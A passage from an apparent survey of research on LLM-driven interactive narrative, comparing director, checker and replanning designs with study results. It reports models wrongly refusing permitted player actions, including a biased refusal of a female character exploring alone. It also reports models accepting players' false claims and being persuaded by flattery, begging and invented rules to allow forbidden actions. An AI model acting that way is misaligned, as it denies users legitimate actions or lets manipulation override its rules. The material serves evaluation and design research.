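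SENNA also doesn't check what the Narrator writes, because the Examiner only checks what the player types. The developers argue that the Narrator is unlikely to break the plan, and that an Examiner working from the same information would only repeat the Narrator's reasoning. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the characters named too early. The second is also doubtful, because a model may answer a narrow question correctly and still fail to apply the answer while writing. For example, in the tests on *Harry Potter* and other series, GPT-4o avoided far more spoilers when it first had to work out where in the story each question belonged. That check applied to the question and not the reply, but it used the same model.

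A simpler check could use ordinary software instead of a language model. The software would search each reply for names that belong only to undiscovered milestones and, if it found one, prompt the Narrator to try again. It would miss secrets revealed without a name, but it would catch the error the developers saw.

### Giving a suspect one fact at a time

The detective game in *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (Rahmati and Zhao, 2026) avoids this weakness by giving the dialogue model much less to reveal. The player questions Adrian Gale, the main suspect in a missing-person case. The software stores the case as a "structured knowledge tree", with one entry per clue. Each entry records a claim, whether the player has learned it yet, and whether it is true, since the suspect's lies are part of the plan. The entry also lists the clues that contradict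 this one and the clues it unlocks.

Three copies of the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, handle each turn. The first picks the available clue that best fits the player's question, or none. The second receives that clue and writes Gale's answer. The third checks whether the answer conveyed the clue. The software marks the clue as revealed and opens the clues beneath it only if this check passes.

A board shows the clues the player has discovered, with question marks for the rest. The player advances by linking two clues that contradict each other. In one session, Gale said a scream was noise from plumbing he was repairing that night, and later said he had been working a night shift. Linking the two statements counted as a contradiction. Finding the right contradictions triggers a scripted concession and opens a new phase with its own tree. Gale confesses only after the fourth phase.

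Thirty-three people played this version for 20 minutes and a model-only version for another 20, in random order. In the model-only version, a single model had the whole story in its prompt. Some story details differed between the versions so that players couldn't reuse what they had learned. Rahmati and Zhao then searched the logs for serious errors, meaning claims that contradicted the written story or sent the player after clues that didn't exist. They didn't count Gale's planned lies or harmless details about his life. The counts by type below follow from the percentages they report.

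| | Model only | Knowledge tree |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a serious error | 17.80% | 6.27% |
| Invented alibis | 88 | 13 |
| Invented people, places or leads | 42 | 27 |
| Contradictions of the setting | 15 | 2 |
| Faulty text or breaks of character | 5 | 0 |
| Accepting the player's false claims | 2 | 7 |
| Players who got a confession | 10 of 33 | 0 of 33 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer invented alibis. A model that has to lie without guidance makes up a story, whereas the tree specifies which lie Gale should use. In the model-only version, Gale often confessed early because players bluffed. One player claimed that the police could track a GPS device that didn't exist in the story. Another pretended to be Gale's lawyer and advised him to confess.

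The last row shows zero because the game keeps the confession locked until the end of the fourth phase, and nobody got that far in 20 minutes. Twenty-four players found at least one contradiction, and 11 of them found three, the most anyone found. The other nine players found none. The tree prevented an early ending, but since no player reached the planned one, the study can't show whether the whole story would have played out as written.

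Rahmati and Zhao also say that the system "entirely prevents premature narrative disclosure", which goes further than their evidence. They counted only confessions as errors and gave no separate figure for the times Gale revealed a smaller fact too abruptly.

The only type of error that increased was accepting the player's false claims. For example, when a player typed that she was Rachel, the kidnapped woman, Gale answered that she was standing right in front of him. The difference is small, at seven cases against two, but it fits the design. The tree controls what Gale may reveal but has no step for rejecting what the player asserts, which SENNA's Examiner does. The two systems protect against different failures, so a creator could reasonably combine them.

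Players noticed little difference between the versions. None of the nine survey questions showed a statistically significant difference after a correction for the number of questions. The ratings leaned towards the tree for a sense of progress, but also for information that seemed to come "out of nowhere", which matches the most common complaint in the written comments. If the first model picks a clue because of a loosely related word, the second has to fit that clue into its next answer, so Gale might bring up some tunnels as though the detective had just mentioned them. Letting him hold back an available clue until the player presses him would help, and Rahmati and Zhao suggest this as future work.

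Only the tree version had the board, the phases and the three-model arrangement, so the study can't separate the tree's effect from theirs. Rahmati and Zhao suspect that the board led players to look for clues instead of trying to trick the model. If so, some of the drop in errors came from easier questions.

### When the judge gets it wrong

Any system that checks player actions depends on the quality of its judge. Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026) tested a judge directly in *CriticaLLM*. CriticaLLM is an automated game master that, much like SENNA, passes every player action through a judge model and rejects those that don't fit the rules, the theme or the situation. It invents its own adventures, so its results can't show whether a model follows a creator's plan.

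Berlaimont and colleagues tried to persuade the judge to allow forbidden actions, using 11 kinds of persuasion that included begging, flattery and false claims about the rules. In one attempt, the player cites a "D&D Advanced Manual" to open a chest from two squares away. The researchers tested four models with ten prompts of each kind, running each prompt 20 times. The models refused most of the time, but Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), allowed forbidden actions much more often than Gemma 2, which has nine billion. A creator therefore can't assume that a larger model will be a stricter judge.

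Six of nine experienced players found the judge's checks easy or fairly easy to get around. One possible reason the checks seemed weaker to players than in the test is that a person can adjust the next attempt after a refusal, whereas the test used fixed prompts. All nine players had at least one action rejected, and six thought the rejections were mostly legitimate.

Some rejections were plainly wrong. The judge refused to let a player shoot an arrow at a ghost because ghosts aren't physical, which is a poor reason in a fantasy game. It also stopped a female character from exploring alone because she was a girl, but let a male character do so. Mistakes like these don't remove any planned event, so a measure of adherence to the plan wouldn't detect them, but they could easily ruin the game for the player.

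### What the structure costs

The creator first has to write down what depends on what. SENNA's Scribe drafts this from the adventure, but a creator who doesn't check the draft may discover a missing condition only when players skip a scene. The knowledge tree takes more work, because every clue needs its links and contradictions, and every phase needs its own tree. To reduce such work when tracking a character's state, Peng and colleagues wrote one default question per state and added only the special cases, instead of writing a question for every possible change between states. This cut the average number of questions from 50 to about 18, while the score fell only from 64.1 to 63.4.

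Checking also takes time. When SENNA opens the door to the hidden chamber, its design requires at least five model calls before the player reads anything: one for the Examiner, two for the Navigator, one between those two to check the conditions, and one for the Narrator. Any search of the adventure adds more. The developers report no response times, so it's unclear how long players waited.

Yes-or-no questions take less computation, though, because a model produces its answer piece by piece and these answers are very short. In tests by Peng and colleagues, they needed about 30 runs of the model per turn, compared with 131 when the model wrote out the new state in prose, and they gave better results.

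The most serious limitation is that a model still answers the questions. Whether the player has defeated the wolf is clear if the wolf is dead, but unclear if the player tamed it or threw it some meat and walked past. SENNA's check relies on a summary of the game, so if the summary leaves out the tracks, a player who found them may still be unable to reach the ruins. A wrong yes can do more lasting damage, because the software stores it and later turns build on it.

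Outside tracking therefore still relies on the model's judgement, but it replaces one large question about the state of the whole story with many small ones. Small questions are easier to answer, and the creator can look up which answer was wrong. Careful wording also helps. In their test, Ma and colleagues use an auditing model to keep a ledger of facts. It counts an event only once it has happened, so a player's intention to fight the wolf doesn't count as defeating it. A creator could write the same rule into each condition.

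The structure also protects only what someone has put into it. *EvolvingWorld* (2026) reports more coherent long simulations when software keeps explicit states, but it tracks only the important things in each place because the context window is limited. A thing's importance may not be obvious until later. In the earlier example, the player threw a rope into a river three scenes before the story needed it. SENNA's Examiner can read the whole graph, so it could object to the throw, but only if the Scribe made a later arrow depend on whether the player has the rope.

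## Using a separate director to steer the characters

A record of the story's progress can stop a player from skipping ahead, but it can't move the story forward. A player can spend the whole evening chatting to the innkeeper without breaking any rule, and never kill the wolf. A director is a component that monitors the plot and intervenes when the story stalls or drifts, usually by telling a character what to do next. The models playing the characters write their own lines within that guidance.

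The argument for using a separate director is that good conversation doesn't produce a plot by itself. Han, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *IBSEN* that building better characters won't solve the problem, because each one responds naturally to the others and nothing in those responses leads to the scene the creator needs. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Drama Llama* that language models tend to go along with whatever the player suggests, even when it is far from what the author had in mind. A character that agrees so easily is poorly suited to protecting the plan. A director can also read the ending and pass on only an instruction, as the thieving housekeeper's scene required.

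### IBSEN's director and actors

IBSEN gives its director a list of plot objectives. For the test, a theatre writer adapted the end of Henrik Ibsen's *Hedda Gabler* into a modern story with 14 objectives. Hedda, now a politician, holds a press conference about the suicide of her former lover, Eilert, and the player takes the role of a journalist called Helson. One early objective is for Hedda's assistant, Berta, to hurry into the hotel lobby and tell Hedda and her husband, George, that the press conference is about to start.

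The system works towards each objective in five steps:

1. The director writes an outline of how the scene could get from its present state to the objective.
2. It turns the outline into a few lines of script, which settle who speaks next and roughly what they say.
3. It sends the next speaker the outline, a short synopsis of the line and some keywords on how to play it, such as "diplomatic".
4. The actor writes the line, drawing on its own character description and memories.
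5. The director checks whether the dialogue has reached the objective. If it has, the next objective begins. If not, the script continues.

The synopsis is a compromise between giving actors the full line, which they often repeated unchanged, and giving them no guidance, which could let them lead the plot away from the objective.

The player gets no instructions and can speak at any point. Unless the player's action completes the objective, the director discards the outline and script and writes new ones for the same objective. In one session, Berta announced the press conference and Helson shouted for her to wait. She apologised and said they really had to go.

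Han and colleagues ran ten plays without a player, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. To keep a play from getting stuck, the software marked an objective as complete if it was still unmet after nine turns. This happened 11 times, for fewer than 10% of the objectives.

That figure overstates the director's success, because some of its verdicts were wrong. Compared with human judgements, they had a precision of 0.82 (the share of "complete" verdicts that were right) and a recall of 0.72 (the share of true completions that it recognised). Ten plays with 14 objectives each make 140, so the director must have declared about 129 complete, about 23 of them wrongly. People would have confirmed the other 106 or so, about three-quarters of the 140. The same figures imply that about 41 of its 89 "not yet" verdicts were also wrong. Han and colleagues found that these failures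 clustered in complex scenes, where the model focused too narrowly on the wording of the objective. Characters who have to keep pursuing an objective they have already completed will tend to repeat themselves, and repetition was one of the faults the researchers reported.

The evidence is thinner when a player takes part. Han and colleagues played Helson themselves in five plays and didn't allow him to act twice in a row. They report that the director usually reached its objective when Helson seldom spoke and was less likely to reach it in time when he spoke often, but they give no counts. The nine-turn limit still applied, so if the player spoke often, the story could move on without the planned scene having taken place.

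The list of objectives also has no entry for facts that must stay hidden. Late in the plan, a judge called Brack hints to Hedda that he knows she gave Eilert the gun. In one session, Helson told the other journalists about the gun before the press conference, and one of them asked Hedda about it in public. Han and colleagues fairly present this as the player influencing the plot, but it also gave away Brack's revelation well before his scene.

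An event can even happen with the opposite of its intended meaning. Hedda should be devastated when George leaves to take over Eilert's research, but in one play she called it wonderful news. Han and colleagues attribute her reaction to the model's safety training. A check that tested only whether George had told her would still pass.

When the researchers removed the director's instructions to the actors, ChatGPT's ratings of the plays fell by 0.05 to 0.07 on a four-point scale. A difference that small, from a handful of plays, doesn't show that the instructions mattered. But the ratings covered logic, coherence and character, so the instructions might have affected the planned events without changing the ratings much.

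### Storylets and their triggers

Unlike IBSEN's director, which shapes every line, the director in Drama Llama acts only when the story reaches a situation that the author has described in advance. The author writes storylets, self-contained pieces of story that become available under certain conditions. Older systems expressed these conditions as program logic, which took a long time to write and debug. Sun and colleagues let authors write the conditions in ordinary language, and they call these conditions triggers.

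Each trigger has a condition and one or more stage directions. After every message, the software works down the author's list of triggers, giving a model the script so far and asking whether each condition is met. It stops at the first yes. It then adds that trigger's next unused stage direction to the script, and the characters and the player react to it.

Sun and colleagues give an example with two characters, Sepideh and Byron, at a meal. The condition is "Has Sepideh noticed Byron withdrawing from the conversation?" In the three stage directions, Sepideh raises her voice to ask if Byron is feeling okay, then angrily suggests he go upstairs to rest, and finally grabs his plate and takes it to the sink.

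Suppose the player is Byron and answers a question about work with "It's fine. Can we talk about something else?" Sepideh replies that he has been distracted all evening. She has clearly noticed, so the check returns yes and the first stage direction appears. Sepideh raises her voice, and the player's reply has led to the scene the author wanted.

Suppose Byron only says that he's going to fetch the salt, but the check wrongly returns yes and Sepideh raises her voice at him. The mistake is likely to spread, because the model judges the whole script and not just the latest line. The script now includes her outburst, which looks like good evidence that she thinks Byron is withdrawing. The next two checks could easily return yes as well, which would put the plate in the sink within three messages and end the author's slow build-up. A correct firing could start the same run, because Sepideh will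 still have noticed Byron withdrawing when the next check happens. Sun and colleagues mention the danger of triggers that set themselves off again, and planned a minimum wait between firings.

Six people with extensive experience of interactive storytelling tried the system. Each wrote one story of their own choice and one about a friend who steps into a couple's argument, using three or four triggers per story on average. All six judged their story about the couple coherent, and five approved of its pacing. Three judged their free-choice story coherent, and four approved of its pacing. Only two or three saw good character development in either story. The participants were rating their own work, based on a playthrough each had already chosen as satisfactory.

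The six also marked whether each trigger had fired at the right moment, but Sun and colleagues don't report the results, which would have been the most useful in the study. One author complained that detection "did not work as expected" and that keeping the triggers consistent took too much attention away from everything else. Another suspected that her very direct triggers had made the scenes short.

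Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a successor called Dramamancer in *An Authoring Framework for LLM-Based Drama Managers* that addresses some of these problems. A storylet fires only when its condition has just become true, which should prevent the run of firings at the dinner table. If no storylet fires for a set number of turns, a fallback one can fire automatically. Dramamancer also puts the author's instruction in the model's prompt instead of adding a stage direction to the story. The same group explains in *Design Techniques for LLM-Powered Interactive Storytelling* (2026) that the model can then work the event in over several lines. This makes the transition smoother, but the model can now recognise the moment correctly and still fail to deliver the event. The group lists errors in recognising the moment and in delivering the event as things to measure, but gives no results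 for either.

### Letting the director revise the plan

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enhanced Immersion and Agency for LLM-based Interactive Drama*, allow the director to change the plan itself, within limits. They build on *From Role-Play to Drama-Interaction* (2024), which divided a story into a chain of consecutive segments. In the version used by Wu and colleagues, each plot point in the chain has a tag, which is false until the event has happened and true afterwards. In its simplest form, one model call handles each turn:

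(updated chain, next action) = Decision(player's input, current chain, memories, observations, script)

The call that ticks off a plot point therefore also chooses what happens next, and no separate check comes between them.

Every five moments, the director first runs a step called plot-based reflection, in which it reviews what the player has been doing and may rewrite one unfinished plot point or insert a new one. Wu and colleagues limited it to one change because the model otherwise made larger changes and brought in unrelated plots.

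The test story comes from the anime *Detective Conan*. A typhoon traps a group of travellers at a railway station, and the player is Conan, a boy detective. An attendant called Masako knows that the stationmaster is an impostor but is too frightened to say so. When a player asked whether someone in the room scared her, the revised plan was for her to give her warning in cryptic terms.

Ten volunteers and ten simulated players each played three versions, and human annotators rated the 60 transcripts from 1 to 5. In the mixed design, one model plays all the characters in the opening scene, then a director with separate actors takes over.

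| Version | Complete story | Progression | Player's influence | Player's intentions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director and actors throughout | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Mixed design | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Mixed design without reflection | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

Reflection raised the two ratings for the player's agency by 0.5 and 0.7, while the rating for a complete story hardly changed. Allowing the plan to change by one plot point at a time seems to have done little harm to the story's completeness, although that rating reflects an annotator's impression rather than a count of planned events.

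The results in the table are less favorable to the director. In the opening scene, replacing the director and actors with one model raised progression from 3.6 to 4.3. Wu and colleagues attribute this to information lost between the director and the actors, and that scene has seven characters to coordinate besides the player.

Some of the director's additions also went wrong. When a player told Masako that she looked unwell and offered to help, reflection had her slip him a note about danger, which belonged to the next scene. The script was hidden from the actors, but the director had all of it in its prompt and copied part of it into the current plan. In the housekeeper example, a director with the theft in its prompt can likewise prepare for it but can also reveal it too early. In another session, a player asked whether anyone liked tennis, and the director added a small tennis court to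 the stationmaster's introduction to the station. The story had no tennis court, so a player who asked to see it couldn't have gone there.

### Comparing arrangements in Open-Theatre

Four of the same researchers worked on *OPEN-THEATRE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit that lets creators keep a script and change how the agents divide the work. The creator writes a script for each scene, with its setting, what each character wants and the plotlines that must happen. The creator can also fix particular lines or events in advance and edit the script while the story is running. When a scene's plotlines are complete, the story moves to the next scene. For example, the character Masako has to hand out towels, but she can stop to answer a question about why she is nervous.

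Xu and colleagues tested the arrangements on three scripts with ten simulated players and had GPT-4o score the transcripts from 1 to 5. The figures below are for versions with the toolkit's memory system, which retrieves relevant earlier events.

| Arrangement | Plot adherence | Character consistency | Coordination | Seconds per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model plays everyone, no director | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 16.8 |
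| Director with an actor for each character | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 40.6 |
| Director with one actor for all characters | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 25.0 |

In tests by Xu and colleagues, the arrangement without a director scored highest on plot adherence, with or without the memory system. This counts against the idea that a director protects the plot. Their definition of plot adherence is loose, covering how well the story progresses and engages the player, and a model did the scoring. But the human ratings collected by Wu and colleagues are consistent with the result. On this evidence, a director with separate actors mainly improves the characters, and it brings a 40-second wait for each turn. Using a single actor for the whole cast recovers much of the lost adherence, probably because one model then has access to what every character is doing.

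### Steering characters by changing their world

An instruction can make a character do something for no reason, like the boss in Harris's example who climbs seven floors instead of taking the elevator. In *Steering Narrative Agents Through a Dynamic Cognitive Framework for Guided Emergent Storytelling*, Yang, Gross and Wampfler (2025) change the character's circumstances instead. In their system, DiriGent, each character has beliefs about how the world is and ideal worlds that express the values and relationships of its roles. *Tension Space Analysis for Emergent Narrative* (2020) had already defined characters in similar terms, and allowed their beliefs to be false. The gap between what a character believes and what it wants is a tension, which gives the character a reason to act. DiriGent uses a language model to find these tensions, then alters the world to strengthen them and so push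 the character towards the storyline.

Suppose the plan needs the housekeeper to leave the house at midnight. IBSEN's director would instruct her to go. A system like DiriGent might instead have a letter arrive saying that her sister is ill. The housekeeper wants her sister to be well and now believes that she isn't, so she has her own reason to leave and can explain it if the player asks. This gives the system looser control, because she might send the gardener with some medicine and stay.

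Yang and colleagues generated stories from five prompts and had both models and people judge them. The characters were better developed and motivated than those in the comparison systems' stories, and the stories still followed the intended storyline. They present this as a step towards interactive stories, where a player could undo the pressure on a character. For example, a player who offered to visit the sister would remove the housekeeper's reason to go out.

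### Forcing the pace

A director can also make sure that some event comes next without choosing which one. *NARRA-GYM for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment for comparing nine models as storytellers. The environment counts exchanges (one player message and one reply) and puts more pressure on the model the longer a scene lasts.

| Exchanges | What the system does |
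|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Adds no pressure |
| 5 to 6 | Encourages sharper developments |
| 7 | Tells the model to prepare for a major change and switches on a check of its replies |
| 8 to 13 | Requires a concrete change, such as a new place, a revelation or higher stakes |
| 14 or more | Steers the story towards a resolution |

Huang, Ma and colleagues call the last level "forced resolution", but it is only a prompt instruction, which the model may not follow.

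The system also looks for stagnation. It intervenes if the player makes the same choice more than once in eight messages, if the characters keep repeating stock phrases of advice, or if two successive summaries of the dialogue match. If the story has stalled and the next reply still contains no real change, the system edits the scene's record to add a revelation, a move, a new goal, higher stakes or new choices, using the first type the story has enough material for.

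These controls move the story forward but don't necessarily keep it on the creator's plan. In NARRA-Gym, the model invents the story from the player's description of their mood, so one revelation may work as well as another. In a creator's story, a revelation forced at the eighth exchange could easily come too early. A creator could adapt the method by replacing the general list of changes with the next planned event. For example, if a player lingered at the inn, the wolf would eventually arrive at the door.

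The study doesn't show how much the controls help, because it compared models in the same environment rather than comparing the environment with and without its controls. Huang, Ma and colleagues examined eight episodes by the highest-scoring model and found stagnant scenes in six. In one episode, the pacing interventions intruded on the story and weakened the player's immersion.

### Who decides that an event has happened

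Like SENNA's agents, all the designs that track plot points depend on a model interpreting the dialogue correctly, but the consequences of a mistake differ between designs.

| Design | Who judges that the moment has come | If the verdict comes too early | If it comes too late | What characters may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBSEN | The director, from the dialogue | The next objective begins without the event | Characters continue until the nine-turn limit | Word each line from a synopsis |
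| Drama Llama | A yes-or-no check on the author's condition | A stage direction appears out of place and is gone | Nothing pushes the story on | Improvise freely between triggers |
| Plot-based reflection | The model that also chooses what happens next | The event drops out of the plan | The scene can't end | Act on a motivation from the director, or directly from the script |
| NARRA-Gym | Software that looks for any real change | A stalled scene passes as progress | The system forces a change nobody needed | Improvise until pressure builds |

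As with SENNA, judging an objective complete too early usually does more damage than judging it too late, because the system has no routine for going back to look for the missing event. IBSEN's turn limit makes this worse, because the system counts an objective as complete after nine turns even if it hasn't been met. It would be safer for the director to stage the event when the limit is reached. For example, Berta could walk in and announce the press conference whatever Helson is saying, which would actually complete the objective. IBSEN's director can already write narration, so this would be a small change. The director in *CoDi* (Kim, Yoo and Cheong, 2025) has similar powers. It can introduce events, choose which characters take part and state outcomes outright.

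A second check could catch some cases where the director marks a plot point as done too early. *Directing the Unscripted* introduces Alt-Mirage, a system for improvised games of deception, which includes a verifier that compares changes in the characters' beliefs with a log of what happened. Characters can lie to each other, but a lie shouldn't become a fact about the world. The same kind of check on plot points would have to find the line in which Berta makes her announcement before the director could mark that point as done.

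Stating outcomes gives the characters less freedom, so a creator might reserve it for the few events that later scenes depend on. Berta's announcement is one, and her exact wording hardly matters. Hedda's reaction to George's news is harder to handle this way. The director could state that she is devastated, but the actor still has to write her next line, and in IBSEN's test the scene went wrong at that step.

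## Changing the plan to fit what the player does

If later scenes depend on only a few events, a creator can fix those events and let the rest of the plan change to suit the player. Supporters of accommodation think this makes better use of a language model than steering the player back to the plan, because the model can write a new scene for almost any action. Lu, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *WhatELSE*, compare two ways of writing the same plan. A creator could specify that an ant falls into the water and a dove saves it by dropping a leaf, or only that a small creature has an accident and another creature saves it. The second version covers a range of stories, so a player who pulls the ant out with a stick is still following the plan.

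Refusing a player's ideas can also make the player stop cooperating. Fisher and colleagues paired students, with one playing an adventurer and the other controlling the rest of the story. In one session, the adventurer set out to return a stolen crown to the heir, but another character stole the key the adventurer had just bought, and then a guard got to the crown first. The player gave up on the quest, killed every other character and reported having no agency at all. This is only one session, but it illustrates the risk.

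### Repairing a broken plan

Robertson and Young's *Modelling Character Knowledge in Plan-Based Interactive Narrative to Extend Accomodative Mediation* treats accommodation as replanning. The planner has to find which later events the player's action has made impossible and replace them with others that lead to the same required points.

Suppose a housekeeper has stolen a necklace, and the player is a guest in the house. The creator requires the family to learn at dinner that the housekeeper is the thief, and the housekeeper to then confess. The full plan has four events.

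| Planned event | What it needs | What it makes true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The player finds an unsent letter in which the housekeeper offers the necklace to a dealer | Nothing | The player has the letter |
| 2. The family sits down to dinner | Nothing | The family is at the table |
| 3. The player reads the letter aloud | The player has the letter, and the family is at the table | The family knows who the thief is |
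| 4. The housekeeper confesses | The family knows, and the housekeeper is in the room | The story can end |

The player feels sorry for the housekeeper and burns the letter before dinner. The planner first checks which later events this affects. Nobody can read a burnt letter, so event 3 is impossible and event 4 loses the knowledge it depended on, but dinner can still go ahead.

Next, the planner works backwards from what the creator requires. The family must know who the thief is before the confession can happen, so the planner looks for another event that would tell them. The dealer can't name the housekeeper, because she never sent the letter. The gardener might have seen her with the jewel box, as long as the story hasn't already placed him somewhere else that night. A better replacement builds on what the player did. The housekeeper finds the ashes and realises that the guest has protected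 her. She whispers her thanks while serving the soup, and the guest's neighbour overhears.

The planner then checks the new events against the rest of the plan. If it had also sent the frightened housekeeper to the station before dinner, she wouldn't be there to confess, so it would have to delay her departure until after the meal. Characters also need reasons for what they do, such as the gratitude that leads the housekeeper to whisper. *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?* (2025) describes a form of planning that requires each character's actions to serve an intention.

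If no replacement works, the system has to intervene, perhaps by having the player find that the fire has gone out. It would also have to intervene if the creator had listed the letter itself as a required point. Accommodation therefore works only when the creator has separated the events that matter from the means of reaching them.

An easier repair is to let the system revise anything the player hasn't observed, an approach Fisher and colleagues describe from later work by Robertson and Young. For example, if the player never opened the desk drawer, it could turn out to contain an earlier draft of the letter. The planned ending then survives almost unchanged, but a player who burned the letter to save the housekeeper may feel cheated, much as they would if the fire had gone out.

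When players can type anything, the system also has to work out what each new action requires and what it changes. *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* describes a system in which a language model generates changes to the story world, and the system records each one with explicit preconditions and effects. If the recorded effects of burning a letter didn't include destroying it, the planner would find nothing to repair, and the guest could still read the letter aloud at dinner.

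### Plans with open parts

*StoryVerse* (Wang, Zhou and Ledo, 2024) lets a writer leave these details open from the start. The writer creates "abstract acts", each with three parts. The goal is what should happen, such as a character getting into a life-threatening accident. The prerequisites are the conditions for the act to begin, and can refer to the state of the world, the player's actions or earlier acts. Placeholders stand for details that are still undecided, so the writer can have someone save X in a later act without deciding in advance who X is.

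When an act's prerequisites hold, a component called the Act Director uses GPT-4 to turn the goal into specific actions for the characters. It then checks the actions in three ways. A model gives feedback on whether they make sense together, a simulated copy of the game tries to carry them out, and a model playing each character assesses whether that character has a reason to act. The Act Director can revise the actions up to twice. Afterwards, a model records who X turned out to be.

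The test used four acts on the theme that kindness is never wasted: one character has an accident, a second saves the first, the second gets into trouble, and the first returns the favour. When an ant, a dove and a hunter were available, the system recreated Aesop's fable. When the ant was dead, the system gave the parts to other animals. In a modern setting, a music student hurt his ankle and an artist helped him. She later spoiled her own work, and his music restored her motivation. The acts described life-threatening events, so the hurt ankle and spoiled work fit them only loosely.

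StoryVerse was a proof of concept with no player study, and the researchers killed the ant themselves by changing a setting. This was an easy case because the ant was already dead when the system assigned characters to roles. If a player killed the ant after the dove had rescued it, the last act would still require the ant to save the dove. Wang and colleagues don't show what the system would do in that case.

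WhatELSE extends the same method and lets the creator choose how general the outline is, from individual moments to a one-line summary. Lu and colleagues describe an imaginary author, Alice, who changes "the hunter" to "a character" so that anyone can threaten the animals. In some of the resulting stories, the system picks an unsuitable villain and the story no longer expresses her moral, so she settles on "a human character with power".

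In Alice's game, the outline calls for an act of "brave assistance" when a hunter threatens a deer. The player, a dove, can fulfil this event by saving the deer. If the player asks a witch for help, the witch saves the deer. If the player does neither, the system chooses another character to save the deer.

Twelve people each wrote and played one story with WhatELSE and another with a simpler prompt-based system. The median rating for how well the plot matched the moral was 6 with WhatELSE and 4 with the other. But the game had only six kinds of action, such as speaking, attacking and saving, so the study doesn't show how the method handles free typing. Another limitation is that the participants were judging their own outlines.

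### What players added to Dejaboom!

Peng, Quaye and colleagues (2024), in *Player-Driven Emergence in LLM-Driven Game Narrative*, studied how often players have ideas worth accommodating. They used Dejaboom!, a text game in which the player relives the day of an explosion until they find and defuse the bomb. The bomb went off after 30 steps and the day began again. GPT-4 wrote the characters' dialogue, while a conventional game engine decided which actions worked. Twenty-eight people played for an hour each, and six defused the bomb.

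GPT-4 then summarised each player's strategies and compared them with those in the designers' own playthroughs. Any strategy without a match counted as emergent. Players produced 53 of these, 43 of them distinct. Eleven, the largest group, were new ways to get information from characters, such as pretending to join the villain Moriarty's plot. Eight involved things the game didn't have, such as a sheriff or a clock, and five were new ways to defuse the bomb, such as persuading Moriarty to do it. This count is generous, since it includes even searching the player's home for useful items.

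The game could rarely act on these ideas. When one player opened a wardrobe and asked what was in it, GPT-4 mentioned a flashlight. The player tried to take it, but the game replied that the flashlight couldn't be added to the inventory. Another player distracted Merlin by asking for a magic lesson and tried to steal his bomb disposal kit, but Merlin said he couldn't hand it over without evidence.

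Peng and colleagues proposed that designers read the logs afterwards and build the best ideas into the game, such as a path on which the player helps the bomber. The creator then approves every change, but the player who had the idea doesn't benefit from it. They also suggest that people who enjoy exploring and experimenting contribute the most, but the evidence is weak, because only two of the six players in that category produced any new strategies.

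### Showing creators what their design allows

A creator who permits a range of stories can't read them all in advance. *ELSEWISE* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows the creator a sample of them. The creator describes the world and characters and writes rules, each with a condition and an effect. One model runs the story, and simulated players with different profiles play it.

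The tool then sorts every round of every story by a question the creator chooses. If the question is how brave a duckling is, a model labels each round as not courageous, partially courageous or courageous. A grid shows the rounds in order down the side and the three labels across the top. Each dot is one round, coloured by story, so the creator can see where the stories cluster and which squares are empty. The creator can also combine two questions in one grid.

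In the researchers' example, an author wants to teach children that a small act of courage can change everything. A duckling lives in a pond ruled by a bullying goose, and if it stands up to the goose, the other ducks join in. The first simulations rarely reach that moment because the duckling's mother keeps discouraging it, so the author makes her more supportive. A grid of courage against happiness then shows that some ducklings end up happy without ever being brave, because they move to another pond. Although leaving is a sensible choice, the author adds a rule that a duckling who tries to leave will realise it has to stay.

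Twelve authors, six of them independent developers who had released interactive stories, tried Elsewise and a version in which they could only playtest the story themselves. The ratings below are medians on a seven-point scale.

| | Elsewise | Playtesting only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in anticipating players' stories | 6 | 3.5 | 0.031 |
| Ease of exploring ideas | 5.5 | 4 | 0.021 |
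| Feeling expressive and creative | 6 | 5 | 0.046 |
| Feeling in control | 6 | 4 | 0.052 |

Both versions gave authors the same means of controlling the story, so the last row measures confidence. The difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Authors saw an average of 54 rounds of play with Elsewise and 17 without it, which probably explains much of the confidence. No human players tried the finished stories, and each simulated story lasted only five rounds, which leaves little time for a plot to drift.

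The authors were cautious about how much agency their stories gave players, giving both versions a median rating of 4. One of them said that a "player can play endlessly, but there is no plot progression". This is a problem for the case for accommodation, because a language model can easily accept every action, but an action that leads nowhere influences only the conversation. Burning the letter affects the story because it changes how the family finds out.

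### Returning from an improvised scene

The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists sustained adaptation during play among the less established uses of AI in games. Sun, Shao and colleagues attempt it in *Towards Self-Evolving Narrative Systems* (2026) by combining prepared scenes with improvised ones. The creator writes a script with key questions that mark the important decisions. Before play, GPT-4o mini turns the script into scenes that follow the intended story and adds some alternatives.

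During play, software converts the player's line and each prepared scene into lists of numbers, p and n, that represent their meaning. It then calculates how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

S = (p · n) / (|p| × |n|)

The result can range from −1 to 1, and the best match decides what happens next:

- At 0.70 or above, the story moves to the matching prepared scene.
- From 0.40 up to 0.70, the model writes a new scene with its own key question and ending condition.
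- Below 0.40, the player stays in the current scene and the plot waits.

In one example, the player is negotiating an escape with a mercenary and becomes curious about his tattoo. The system writes a scene about the tattoo, and once the characters have acknowledged its secret, the story returns to the deal. In another, the player stares at a puddle. The character describes the blood and sewage in it and says it's time to move.

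This rule works least well for original ideas. An action unlike anything in the prepared scenes will tend to score below 0.40, so the system treats it the same as a trivial action, such as staring at a puddle. Players are therefore most likely to change the story with ideas that are already fairly close to it. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the score can't distinguish a refusal from a postponement when the wording is similar.

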